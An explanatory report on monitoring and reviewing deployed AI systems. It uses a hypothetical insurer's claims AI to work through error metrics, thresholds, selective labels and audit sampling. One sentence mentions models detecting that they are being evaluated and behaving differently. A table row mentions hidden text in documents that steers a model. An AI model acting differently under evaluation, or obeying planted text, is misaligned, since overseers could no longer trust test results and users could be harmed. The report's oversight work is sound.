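# Metrics and review procedures for overseeing deployed AI systems

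## What it means to oversee an AI system in use

Overseeing an AI system in use means finding out how well it performs and getting it changed, restricted or stopped when it performs badly. A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software. An overseer is a person or body responsible for judging such a system and able to act on that judgement. A claims director, a hospital committee or a regulator can be an overseer. Someone who watches the system's results every day but cannot get anything changed is not an overseer.

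Engineers monitored software in operation long before they deployed AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how software teams were converging by 2008 on "DevOps", the practice of building automated checks into development and operation. Similar practices for machine learning followed, but Rao and colleagues think these tools cover only a small part of what an advanced AI system needs. For example, a system that handles insurance claims can run for a month without a fault and answer in seconds, yet still refuse people with valid claims.

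A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 small claims a month, for losses such as broken phones and missing luggage. Until recently, its staff decided them all, but an AI system now does. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, reads the claim form and its attachments. Written instructions set out how the insurer interprets its policies, a lookup tool retrieves the details of the customer's cover, and ordinary software pays the claim or sends the refusal. The model came from an outside developer. A few claims handlers remain to deal with complaints and check some of the system's decisions.

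Oversight of this system is a cycle. The insurer's managers agree on what counts as good performance, how to record it, and at what value they will step in. They collect evidence, such as the system's decisions, complaints, and cases in which a handler reversed the system. Graders mark some of those decisions right or wrong. An analyst compares the marks with those of earlier months to work out whether a dip is a real decline or ordinary fluctuation. A review meeting settles what the findings mean and who has to act on them. Somebody then makes the correction, which may be a new line in the instructions, a repair to the lookup tool, or a decision to hand one type of claim back to staff. The correction changes the system slightly, so the cycle starts again.

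The steps depend heavily on one another. If the managers never agreed whether a correct payment that arrives five weeks late counts as a success, two graders will mark it differently, and the analyst's monthly comparison will partly depend on who did the marking. The cycle can also fail just before the correction. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who work on products that use language models. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes teams that had gathered evaluation data but could not use it to make improvements. These teams could not tell whether a failure came from the instructions, the component that fetches documents, or the model.

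### Who can see what

The developer of the insurer's model knows how it performed in tests and can watch for faults that appear across many customers, but does not know whether the insurer was right to refuse a particular claim for a suitcase. Rao and colleagues, citing a 2024 index of developers' transparency, write that a developer learns how others use its model only if the organisations that deploy it monitor that use, or hear about it from customers, and pass the information back.

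The deploying organisation, here the insurer, holds the records of claims, payments and complaints, so it is the only party that can readily connect a decision with what happened afterwards. But it sees little of the model's inner workings and may struggle to keep up with its supplier. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that it was hard to adapt to vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor each new feature before using it.

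A front-line reviewer, such as a claims handler, sees a single case more fully than anyone else but does not see the other 9,999 cases. For that one case, she has the photographs, the customer's earlier claims and the explanation given over the telephone.

An outside auditor is independent but relies on the other parties for access and information. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover an objective hidden in a model. Success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. One participant in their workshops said that third-party evaluations are often one-off, so an auditor may know the system only as it was at the time of the audit.

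The parties cannot simply pool their information. Logs of a system's activity may contain personal data that the law forbids a company to share without consent, and a supplier's privacy promises to its business customers can also block sharing. The parties therefore have to divide the work in some way. For health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track stability and drift (a change over time in the inputs to a system, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers), while hospitals and other adopters check whether the clinical workflow is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on how organisations integrate and use a model, data on use within one application, and data on impacts and incidents. The insurer holds most of the last two kinds of data in its case, which is a good reason for it to carry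 the main responsibility for oversight.

Within an organisation, too, different people can answer different questions. In the interview guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), the assessor asks developers which metrics they use in real-world contexts and how they chose them. The assessor asks deployers how they determine who benefits and who is harmed. Leaders are asked how much the system improves on existing baselines, who monitors it, and what would cause them to shut it down. The shutdown question is a quick way to find out whether anyone oversees the system. If no manager at the insurer can name a result that would make them switch it off, nobody there is overseeing it, even if people receive reports about it.

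### Why tests before release do not settle the question

The insurer presumably tested its system before using it with customers. Such tests catch many faults before they hurt anyone and provide a baseline for later monitoring, but they leave much unknown.

One reason is that real inputs differ from test inputs. Rao and colleagues point out that developers run most pre-release evaluations in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the variety of exchanges in real use. The insurer probably tested its system on tidy claims from its archive, but real claimants describe two accidents on one form, photograph a receipt in poor light, or write in a language the tests did not include. Recent models have also sometimes detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

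A language model usually produces text with some randomness, so the same claim submitted twice can get two different decisions. Suppose the system decides a certain kind of claim correctly nineteen times in twenty. A tester who tries one such claim once will probably see a correct decision and move on. But if 400 such claims arrive in a month, the system will decide about 20 of them wrongly.

The system also changes after it is tested. Developers replace their models, and a better model can make a particular product worse. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams tune their instructions and checks to one model's behaviour, find that a newer model breaks the workflow, and end up running both. The software around the model changes too, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that failures can arise in other components or in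 the way components fit together. If the insurer's technicians rename a field in the policy database, the lookup tool may return an empty page, and the model may refuse every claim on that policy for lack of cover. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem. Van der Maden and colleagues therefore distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating a product, which includes the interface, the workflow and the setting, and overseers have to judge the product.

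### What there is to monitor

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is an attempt to survey this field. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for experts from federal agencies, one for invited outside experts, and a large one for members of a NIST consortium on AI. Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250 participants, although the attendance they list for the three events (33, 26 and 157) adds up to 216. They also reviewed literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87, none released after June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings. This produced six categories of monitoring, which the table applies to the insurer.

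| Category | Question | What the insurer might look at |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of claims that it decides correctly |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours of downtime; time taken to answer a claim |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether claimants understand a refusal letter |
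| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Forged receipts; hidden text in a document that steers the model |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, rules and directives? | Whether refusals contain what the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers have stopped claiming what they are due |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* adopts them for audits and gives the example of a safety failure caused by the way people and an AI system interact. If a handler at the insurer has stopped reading the files before confirming the system's refusals, that is a human-factors problem, but it will appear in the figures as wrong decisions.

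Practitioners were least sure which quantities to record, which a list of categories does not specify. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The literature contained similar complaints, including a warning that the absence of standard metrics can produce misleading measures of performance. On functionality, participants seemed fairly clear about their targets but wanted better methods and tools for reaching them, along with baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. On compliance, they were mainly unsure what to look for. Others were unsure about the later steps of the cycle, namely what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly and who has the power to act on it. Participants also had not settled how often to monitor or how monitoring differs from an audit.

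The organisers did not record the workshops, so the quotations are near-verbatim notes, and Rao and colleagues do not count how many participants shared each worry. The workshops show that informed people in government, industry and universities were unsure what to measure in the spring of 2025, but not what share of organisations are in that position.

### How teams judge the agents they have deployed

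Pan and colleagues provide numbers on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools, with some freedom to choose what to do next. Between April and November 2025 they conducted 20 case studies by interviewing the teams behind such systems, and they also ran an online survey. The survey received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about agents in production or in a pilot. Most of the questions were optional, so the percentages are often based on far fewer than 86 answers.

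Thirty-one respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% reported human checking, 52% a model judge (an AI model that grades the outputs of an AI system) and 42% rule-based checks; 39% combined human checking with a model judge. In their abstract, Pan and colleagues write that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". That claim is stronger than the survey supports, because respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in the system's output and did not say which one they relied on most. The sample was also small and not random, since the researchers recruited through their own professional networks and through events on agents. Even if the 31 had been drawn at random from all teams with deployed agents, the 95% confidence interval around 74% would run from about 57% to 86%.

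Fewer teams knew whether their agent was better than what it replaced. Only 39% had compared it with a non-agent alternative, and 26% reported that they had no meaningful baseline, which is the performance a system is compared against, such as that of the staff or software that did the job before. The remaining 35%, roughly, thought an alternative might exist but had never made a formal comparison. Pan and colleagues give no separate count of responses to this question, but the unrounded figure for the first group, 38.7%, would match 12 out of 31.

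The case studies show the same pattern. Fifteen of the 20 teams (75%) worked without a benchmark set, a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of a system. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, one had experts label cases from scratch and four drew on existing material such as logs and support tickets. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat all these findings as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. That caution seems right, especially now that a year has passed.

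The insurer should be careful about taking comfort from how common human checking is, because it has removed the person from most of its 10,000 monthly decisions. In the survey, 68% of 60 deployed agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person had to step in, and in many of the case studies an expert approved the agent's proposal before it took effect. Putting a handler back on every claim would defeat the purpose of buying the system. The closest real counterpart among the case studies is an agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from health insurers. The team behind it gets feedback late, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

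The insurer has a possible baseline, which a quarter of the survey's respondents said they lacked, because its staff decided the same kinds of claim for years and the files survive. Using the files will take some work, since the old process combined handlers' judgement with older software and a supervisor's signature. One human-resources agent in the case studies replaced a similar mix of people and programs, and Pan and colleagues found that such mixes are hard to compare with an agent in isolation. The files also include some decisions that the staff got wrong.

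## Agreeing on performance measures and thresholds

The insurer bought its AI system to settle small claims correctly and quickly. Before anyone can check whether it does, the managers have to write a specification that defines a correct settlement and sets a limit on mistakes.

The people setting the measures first decide what to count as right or wrong. A single insurance claim requires three answers from the system: whether the policy covers the loss, whether the evidence supports the claim, and how much to pay. If the system gets each answer right 97% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all three right on only about 91% of claims (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). A supplier could therefore accurately report 97% while a complaints manager accurately reports 91%.

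The unit could also be the customer. Suppose the system denies four luggage claims from one traveller because it misreads her policy the same way each time. Those four errors provide much less evidence about the system than four unrelated ones would. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an organisation can rely on an AI agent, and it requires the unit sampled to match the unit that the conclusion is about. Five runs of the same case still count as one case. The insurer chooses the claim as its unit because it pays or denies each claim as a whole.

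Next, the managers define success. Chatrath and colleagues separate what an evaluator measures from the rule that combines those measurements into a success or a failure. Their running example is an agent that audits patient records, for instance to check whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the patient's earlier blood results, check the time of the scan and apply the clinical standard. A hospital may decide in advance that a correct verdict counts as a failure if the agent skipped one of these steps. The insurer's managers face a similar choice about a correct payment that arrives five weeks late. They decide to track delays separately, which leaves two kinds of error: denying a valid claim and paying an invalid one.

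They then set the cost of a wrongful payment at 150 and the cost of a wrongful denial at 400, which covers handling the complaint, losing some customers, and the claimant's trouble.

### Counting the same errors in different ways

When staff decided all the claims, they wrongly denied 3% of them and wrongly paid 5%. The AI system wrongly denies 5% and wrongly pays 2%. If 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims are valid, the numbers look like this:

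| | Staff | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims paid | 7,700 | 7,500 |
| Valid claims denied | 300 | 500 |
| Invalid claims denied | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Invalid claims paid | 500 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct:

accuracy = correct decisions / all decisions

It comes to 92% for the staff and 93% for the AI system.

Two further measures separate the kinds of error. If a denial is the "positive" result, as when a test flags a problem, then:

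false positive rate = valid claims denied / all valid claims

false negative rate = invalid claims paid / all invalid claims

The false positive rate is 3.75% for the staff and 6.25% for the AI system. The false negative rate is 25% for the staff and 10% for the AI system. The system's 6.25% and the 5% quoted above are based on the same 500 denials. The 6.25% is a percentage of valid claims and the 5% is a percentage of all claims, so a specification has to name the denominator.

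Expected cost per case weights each error by its cost:

expected cost = (share wrongly denied × cost of a wrongful denial) + (share wrongly paid × cost of a wrongful payment)

The expected cost of errors per claim is 0.03 × 400 + 0.05 × 150 = 19.5 for the staff and 0.05 × 400 + 0.02 × 150 = 23 for the AI system. The AI system makes 100 fewer errors a month in total but 200 more of the expensive kind, so its errors cost 3.5 more per claim, or 35,000 a month. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on whether the insurer's managers chose to measure accuracy or the cost of errors.

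This figure covers only the cost of errors. If the system saves more than 3.5 per claim in staff time, the total cost still falls, although customers bear part of the cost of wrongful denials and may see none of the savings. Chatrath and colleagues use "cost" to mean the expense of running the agent and of human review, and they treat harm from errors as a separate, optional limit. Anyone comparing two figures for cost per case should check which costs each includes.

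*AI Monitoring*, an account from health care leaders convened by the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a similar reversal in a real health system. A model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital passed the usual threshold on "area under the curve", the chance that a model ranks a random patient who will be readmitted above a random patient who will not. The oversight committee then asked how often the model was right when it flagged a patient as high-risk, and found that most of its flags were wrong.

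A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will be readmitted, and that the model flags 60 of them and 180 of the other 900. It ranks patients fairly well, but three in four of its flags are false alarms, and IHI warns that a care team will soon learn to ignore alerts like these. By the same calculation, about 17% of the insurer's staff denials were wrong, compared with about 22% of the AI system's.

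Calibration is the match between how confident a system claims to be and how often it is right. Of the claims that it decides with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. An analyst sorts the claims into bands by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

calibration error = sum over bands of (claims in band / all claims) × |share correct − average confidence|

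Suppose the insurer's system has an average confidence of 98% on 6,000 claims and gets 97% of them right, and has an average confidence of 95% on the other 4,000 and gets 87% right. Its overall accuracy is still 93%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points, and 3.2 of those points come from the 4,000 claims on which the system is more overconfident.

Good calibration alone does not help the insurer decide which claims a person should check. A system that stated 93% confidence on every claim would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone find the errors. For that, the system must be less confident on the claims that it gets wrong, a property called discrimination. With it, the insurer can send low-confidence claims to handlers, and the share of correct decisions becomes:

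(share decided by the system alone × share of those correct) + (share sent to handlers × share of those correct)

If handlers take the 4,000 overconfident claims and get 92% right, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 95%. But Chatrath and colleagues point out that the cases sent to people may be harder than average. If handlers get only 87% of them right, the insurer gains nothing from the extra work.

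Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. These shares apply to one oversight rule, which accepts or escalates a case according to the agent's stated confidence. The method relies on an assumption about how well human reviewers perform when nobody has measured their performance.

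### Targets, thresholds and actions

The staff's record gives the insurer its baseline. The target is the performance the managers want, and the threshold is the value that triggers an agreed action. The two usually differ. The managers want the system's wrongful denials to fall from 5% to the staff's 3%, but a threshold of 3% would trigger the action immediately. They set the threshold at 6%, which they regard as intolerable even for a month. A threshold also has to allow for sampling noise, because a monthly figure based on a sample varies a little by chance.

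Overall figures can hide a group that fares much worse. Suppose the system wrongly denies 120 of the 1,000 monthly claims from people writing in a second language, and 380 of the other 9,000. The overall rate is still 5%, but the rates for the two groups are 12% and about 4%. The specification therefore lists the groups for which the insurer will calculate the figures separately.

Someone must also be answerable for the result. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a framework for small and medium-sized companies, makes the business owner of a process accountable for monitoring quality, with IT in a consulting role. That seems right for the insurer, since a wrongful denial harms the claims department and its customers. The framework also recommends a one-page charter for each agent that includes forbidden actions and a shutdown procedure.

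The insurer's specification fits on a page too:

| Part | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One claim |
| Errors | Denying a valid claim; paying an invalid one |
| Costs | 400 for a wrongful denial; 150 for a wrongful payment |
| Measures | Expected error cost per claim; wrongful denials as a share of all claims |
| Baseline | The staff's record: 19.5 and 3% |
| Target | No worse than the baseline within six months |
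| Threshold | Wrongful denials above 6% in any month |
| Breakdown | Type of claim; whether the claimant writes in a second language |
| Data source | A random sample of claims, which handlers decide again without seeing the system's decision |
| Person responsible | The claims director |
| Action on a breach | Handlers check every denial in the worst-affected type of claim until technicians find the cause |

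IHI's shorter minimum for health systems consists of a fixed schedule, named metrics in a stated format, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep using the tool. IHI also recommends stricter monitoring for riskier tools, so that a model that influences the treatment of acutely ill patients gets far more attention than one that helps schedule appointments.

### Who has to agree

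The people with a stake in these entries want different things. A finance manager sees every wrongful payment in the accounts, but a wrongful denial looks like a saving unless the customer complains. Claims handlers answer the angry calls and fix the mistakes, so they care about the time this takes, which Koch and Wellbrock call hidden correction time. The supplier wants a measure it can control, such as the model's accuracy on complete files, and does not want to answer for errors caused by the insurer's lookup tool. Customers want their claims paid, or at least an explanation they can understand.

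Leaving out one of these parties can result in a system that is never deployed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes developers who built a tool for tagging business documents without adequately consulting the employees meant to use it. One of the tool's designers spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the company never deployed it. In a housing agency, an employee who was to use an AI system wanted concrete information on its downstream effects but had no way to get it.

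The people affected by a system are the hardest to include. The same employee doubted that people in need of housing would understand the study's interview questions, and the researchers did not interview any of them. IHI mentions organisations that share responsibility for each model between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional, with no role for patients. The insurer could at least ask some customers whose claims it wrongly denied how the denial affected them.

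When the parties disagree, they should work out whether the dispute is over facts or costs. Suppose the supplier believes the true rate of wrongful denials is 4%, because handlers have marked some correct denials as mistakes. At 4%, the AI system's expected cost would be 19, slightly less than the staff's 19.5. The insurer can settle this factual disagreement by examining more claims and rechecking the disputed ones.

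Suppose the finance manager accepts the 5% but values a wrongful denial at only 200, because he counts the insurer's expenses but not the customer's trouble. The AI system then costs 13 per claim and the staff 13.5. Examining more claims will not resolve this, because he and the complaints manager disagree about whose losses should count. Someone with authority has to choose, and the specification should record who made the choice.

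Arithmetic can still narrow the dispute. If a wrongful payment costs 150, the staff are cheaper whenever a wrongful denial costs more than 225. Two managers who put the cost of a wrongful denial at 300 and 500 don't need to agree on a figure, because the staff are cheaper at both. Some disputes over costs also depend partly on facts, such as how many customers leave after a wrongful denial.

### Fixing measures before seeing results

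If the insurer's managers wait for the results before choosing a measure, whoever championed the AI system can say it beats the staff by 93% to 92%. The head of complaints can reply that it costs 23 per claim, compared with 19.5 for the staff. Both would be right, but each would have picked the measure that suited them.

Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by choosing the oversight rule, including its confidence cut-off, on one set of cases. They then freeze the rule and test it on a separate set. If it fails, they report it as not qualified, or the evidence as insufficient, rather than adjusting it until it passes. Any later change requires a fresh set of cases. The insurer could do something similar by signing its specification in March and counting from April.

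Applying this too rigidly can be harmful, as the hospital example shows. The committee asked its most useful question after the model had passed the agreed test, and a ban on new measures would have left clinicians with continual false alarms. Overseers should be free to add a measure late, provided they record when and why they did so and keep reporting the old one. They can reasonably act at once on a late finding that a system is doing harm, but they should be more suspicious of a late change that makes a system look better and wait for new data before accepting it.

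### What published indicator sets measure

Overseers of AI agents can borrow from published lists of indicators, but these lists measure quite different things. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) proposes seven indicators for organisations that run many agents, with thresholds for four levels of maturity. An organisation must meet all seven thresholds to reach a level. The table shows the thresholds for Level 2, the first level above "ad hoc", and the basis that Prakash and colleagues state for each. This report added the classification in the second column.

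| Indicator | Kind | Level 2 threshold | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | Administration | At least 80% | Expert-derived |
| Median time to revoke a retired agent's credentials | Administration | At most 14 days | Expert-derived |
| Agents' tool calls logged | Administration | At least 60% | Regulatory expectation |
| Agents running without an active owner or approval | Administration | At most 10% | Simulation parameter |
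| Workflows limited to the minimum necessary patient data | Administration | At least 60% | Regulatory expectation |
| Agents operating outside their approved configuration | Administration | At most 15% | Assumption |
| Incidents per agent per month | Performance | At most 0.10 | Expert-derived |

Administrative measures track whether people keep their records and permissions in order. They are easy to collect and useful, since nobody is likely to correct an agent that has no owner. But the insurer's system could have a named owner and complete logs and still wrongly deny 500 claims a month.

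None of the seven thresholds is based on field data. Prakash and colleagues tested their framework in a simulation of three invented health care organisations, because no organisation had yet produced data from using it. They report 56–63% fewer incidents than with no governance. However, they assumed how often things go wrong and how often each form of governance catches them, so the simulation cannot show that the thresholds are set at the right levels.

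The simulation does illustrate how an organisation can meet administrative thresholds and still have too many incidents. After six simulated months, the medium-sized organisation's average figures met all six administrative thresholds for Level 2 but missed the one for incidents, at 0.12 against a threshold of 0.10. The share of agents without an owner predicted the next month's incidents moderately well in that organisation (a correlation of 0.60), but in the largest organisation the correlation was negative.

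In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure only how agents behave, using twelve metrics that cover consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability, and safety. They measure consistency of outcome by running each task several times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

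One study of AI agent reliability leaves safety out of its overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still average well. The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small gains in overall reliability across 24 months of releases. The most common violation in a customer service simulation, and one that should interest insurers, was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

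Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds before an agent goes into production, but let each organisation choose the numbers. They also describe their own choice of metrics as subjective.

Koch and Wellbrock's list mixes both kinds, including cycle time, rework and the severity of errors, but also training coverage and the completeness of audit records. Their proposal is conceptual, has no field data and sets no thresholds. Its most useful passage is on the override rate, the share of cases in which a person replaces the system's output. A high rate points to a poor agent or unclear rules. A low rate may mean the agent is excellent or that people have stopped checking, so Koch and Wellbrock advise reading the rate together with sample audits.

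*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a more direct test, the reviewer catch rate. If the insurer slipped 50 decisions it knew were wrong into the handlers' queue and the handlers caught 40, the rate would be 80%.

The insurer's specification also mixes evidence and judgement. The 3% baseline comes from past files, but the 6% threshold is its managers' judgement. That is a reasonable way to begin, as long as they note the basis beside each number, as Prakash and colleagues do, and revise the judgements as evidence comes in.

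### Common measures or measures for one use

The case for use-specific measures is that errors matter only in relation to a task. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) suggests judging coding agents by how many of their changes pass every delivery check per hour of human review, and how many later cause an incident or have to be withdrawn. These measures suit a software team but are useless to a claims department. In the assurance study, one expert repeatedly called the researchers' general framework too high-level, and participants noted that words such as "harm" mean different things in finance and health care.

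Common measures make comparison possible and spare small organisations from inventing their own. A participant in the workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained that shared monitoring tools were hard to build because each use case had its own logic for generating metrics. Another expert in the assurance study valued a standard framework because it promotes "a mutual understanding of what good looks like".

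Chatrath and colleagues offer a workable compromise in which each workflow keeps its own definition of success but all go through the same qualification procedure. Insurers could likewise agree to calculate wrongful denials the same way, with the same denominator, while each assigns its own costs. Thresholds are the hardest part to share, because they depend on those costs and on how well the previous process worked. A wrongful denial rate of 4% would be a setback for this insurer, whose staff had a rate of 3%, but an improvement for one whose staff had a rate of 6%.

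## Why it is hard to see how well a system performs

The insurer's managers have agreed to count wrongful denials and wrongful payments, but the insurer's ordinary records don't show which decisions were wrong. To count errors, the managers need ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome that someone can check an output against. For most claims, nobody learns the ground truth unless someone looks for it.

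### Correct answers that arrive late or never

When a claimant appeals and wins, the insurer learns that it should have paid, but appeals take time. Suppose each month's denials eventually lead to 100 successful appeals, 20 in the same month, 50 in the next and 30 in the month after that. At the end of June, an analyst counts the successful appeals so far by the month of the original denial and finds 100 for April, 70 for May and 20 for June. The system seems to be improving quickly, although it hasn't changed.

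The analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing months at the same age, for instance by counting only appeals that succeed in the month of the decision. The comparison is then fair but uses only a fifth of the cases. If she waits for all of them, she won't learn the full extent of an April fault until the end of June, after the system has decided another 20,000 claims.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with medical models that diagnose or predict illness. Correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, and clinicians may notice a decline in performance only after it has harmed patients. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

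One proposed remedy is to have software first test whether the incoming data have changed, which requires no correct answers if it looks only at the inputs. If the data have changed, staff collect enough correct answers to test whether performance has fallen. This saves work but can miss errors. For example, if an insurer changes its policy to cover phones left in taxis, the claim forms will look the same as before, but the correct decisions will change. Monitoring the inputs also won't reveal a system that was wrong from the start.

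### Selective labels

Waiting longer would not give the insurer a full count either. Of 10,000 claims, the system denies 2,300 and pays 7,700. Suppose a fifth of the wrongly denied claimants appeal and win:

| | True number | Number the insurer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims denied | 500 | 100 |
| Invalid claims paid | 200 | 0 |
| All errors | 700 (7%) | 100 (1%) |

The other 400 wrongly denied claimants give up, and the 200 who were paid by mistake have no reason to write in. Their payments look like any others in the accounts. The insurer could lower its apparent error rate by making appeals harder. If it adds a long form and only a tenth of the wrongly denied claimants persist, the apparent rate falls to 0.5%.

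It is hard to measure a system's performance when the correct answer becomes known only for some cases, and which ones depends on the decision made. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them, perhaps partly for reasons nobody wrote down.

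Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a program would choose better than the judge. She can't assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released one with the same file. If the judge jailed people who seemed hostile in court, the jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with the same files, and a program that would have released them will look safer than it is.

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researcher has the program pick out the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, as if to jail them, and compares the record of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. She never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done,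 because everyone in both groups was actually released.

Contraction would not help the insurer judge its present system, because the method needs several decision-makers who differ in leniency, and one AI system has replaced nearly all of them. Also, paying a claim does not reveal whether it was valid, whereas releasing a defendant reveals whether he returns to court.

Lenders have the same problem as courts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether a program could improve its decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the program would have refused, he could check whether the borrower repaid. But he had no repayment data for applicants whom an officer had refused and the program would have approved. Testing the program only on approved applicants does not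 solve this problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit models in which such tests systematically misrepresented accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

D'Amour also points out that the visible and invisible errors hurt different people. The lender loses money on a bad loan and can see the loss in its accounts, while a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant.

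Newer statistical methods recover part of the missing information. D'Amour explains one by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to people with or without AI advice. The trial can measure exactly how much better or worse people decide with the advice, but it gives only a range for an AI system acting alone.

Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, loan officers refuse 60 whom the program would accept. If all 60 would have repaid, the officers made 60 errors that the program would have avoided, and if all 60 would have defaulted, the program would have made 60 errors that the officers avoided. With both kinds of error weighted equally, the difference between the two error counts is uncertain by 120 per 1,000 applicants, or 12 percentage points. Combining the data from both halves of the trial can narrow this range but usually can't eliminate it.

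### Checking a random sample of all decisions

A claims handler can reopen a denied claim and work out whether it was valid, whereas a judge can't tell from a jailed man's file whether he would have come back to court. If handlers decide a random sample of all claims again, as the insurer's specification requires, every error has the same chance of turning up, whether or not anyone complained.

Suppose the handlers check one claim in 20, or 500 a month. On average, they will find 25 wrongful denials and 10 wrongful payments. These 35 errors match the true rate of 7%, although chance will usually move a single month's figure by up to about two percentage points either way. Checking a sample removes the bias that comes from relying on appeals, but the handlers can still make mistakes.

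At 20 minutes a claim, the checks take about 167 hours a month, roughly one handler's full-time work. If an hour costs the insurer 40, the checks cost about 6,700 a month. The system's errors cost 23 per claim, or 230,000 a month, so the checks seem well worth the cost. They also let the insurer pay 25 claimants whom it wrongly refused, about 20 of whom would not have won an appeal.

Overseers who check only suspicious cases to save money miss any errors among the rest. If the insurer's handlers checked only denials, for example, they would never find a wrongful payment. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing labels that an AI model has assigned to records, says it is common to check only the records that the model flagged. The paper recommends adding a random sample of the unflagged records and hiding the outcome from the people who do the checking, so that it can't influence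 their judgement.

Handlers can still check risky cases more often, as long as the analyst corrects for it. Suppose they check one denial in five and one payment in 50, which comes to 460 denials and 154 payments. On average, they find 100 wrongful denials and 4 wrongful payments. Dividing 104 by 614 gives an error rate of 17%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many denials. The analyst has to count each wrongful denial five times and each wrongful payment 50 times:

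estimated errors = 100 × 5 + 4 × 50 = 700

The estimate for payments is imprecise because one more or one fewer case in the sample changes it by 50. In a test in *Who Is the Regression About?*, the method produced no verdict after a pilot of 400 records found only four missed cases.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that when a system's own scores determine which cases people audit, an unweighted average of the audited cases can converge on the wrong answer no matter how many cases they audit.

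Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use similar weights for a different purpose, which is to catch errors before they take effect. An expert checks every decision on which the system's confidence falls below a cut-off, and spot-checks the others with a small fixed probability. The cut-off moves each time the expert finds an error:

change in cut-off = step size × (1 − p − α) / p

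Here p is the probability that the expert would check that decision, and α is the share of errors that overseers are willing to let through unchecked. Suppose α is 20% and the spot-check probability is 5%. Finding an error below the cut-off, where the expert checks every decision (p = 1), lowers the cut-off by 0.2 steps. Finding an error in a spot check raises it by 15 steps, because for each error found this way, about 19 others probably went unchecked.

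Gibbs and colleagues prove a limit on how far the share of errors that escape can be from α:

gap ≤ (1 / step size + 1 / spot-check probability) / expected number of errors

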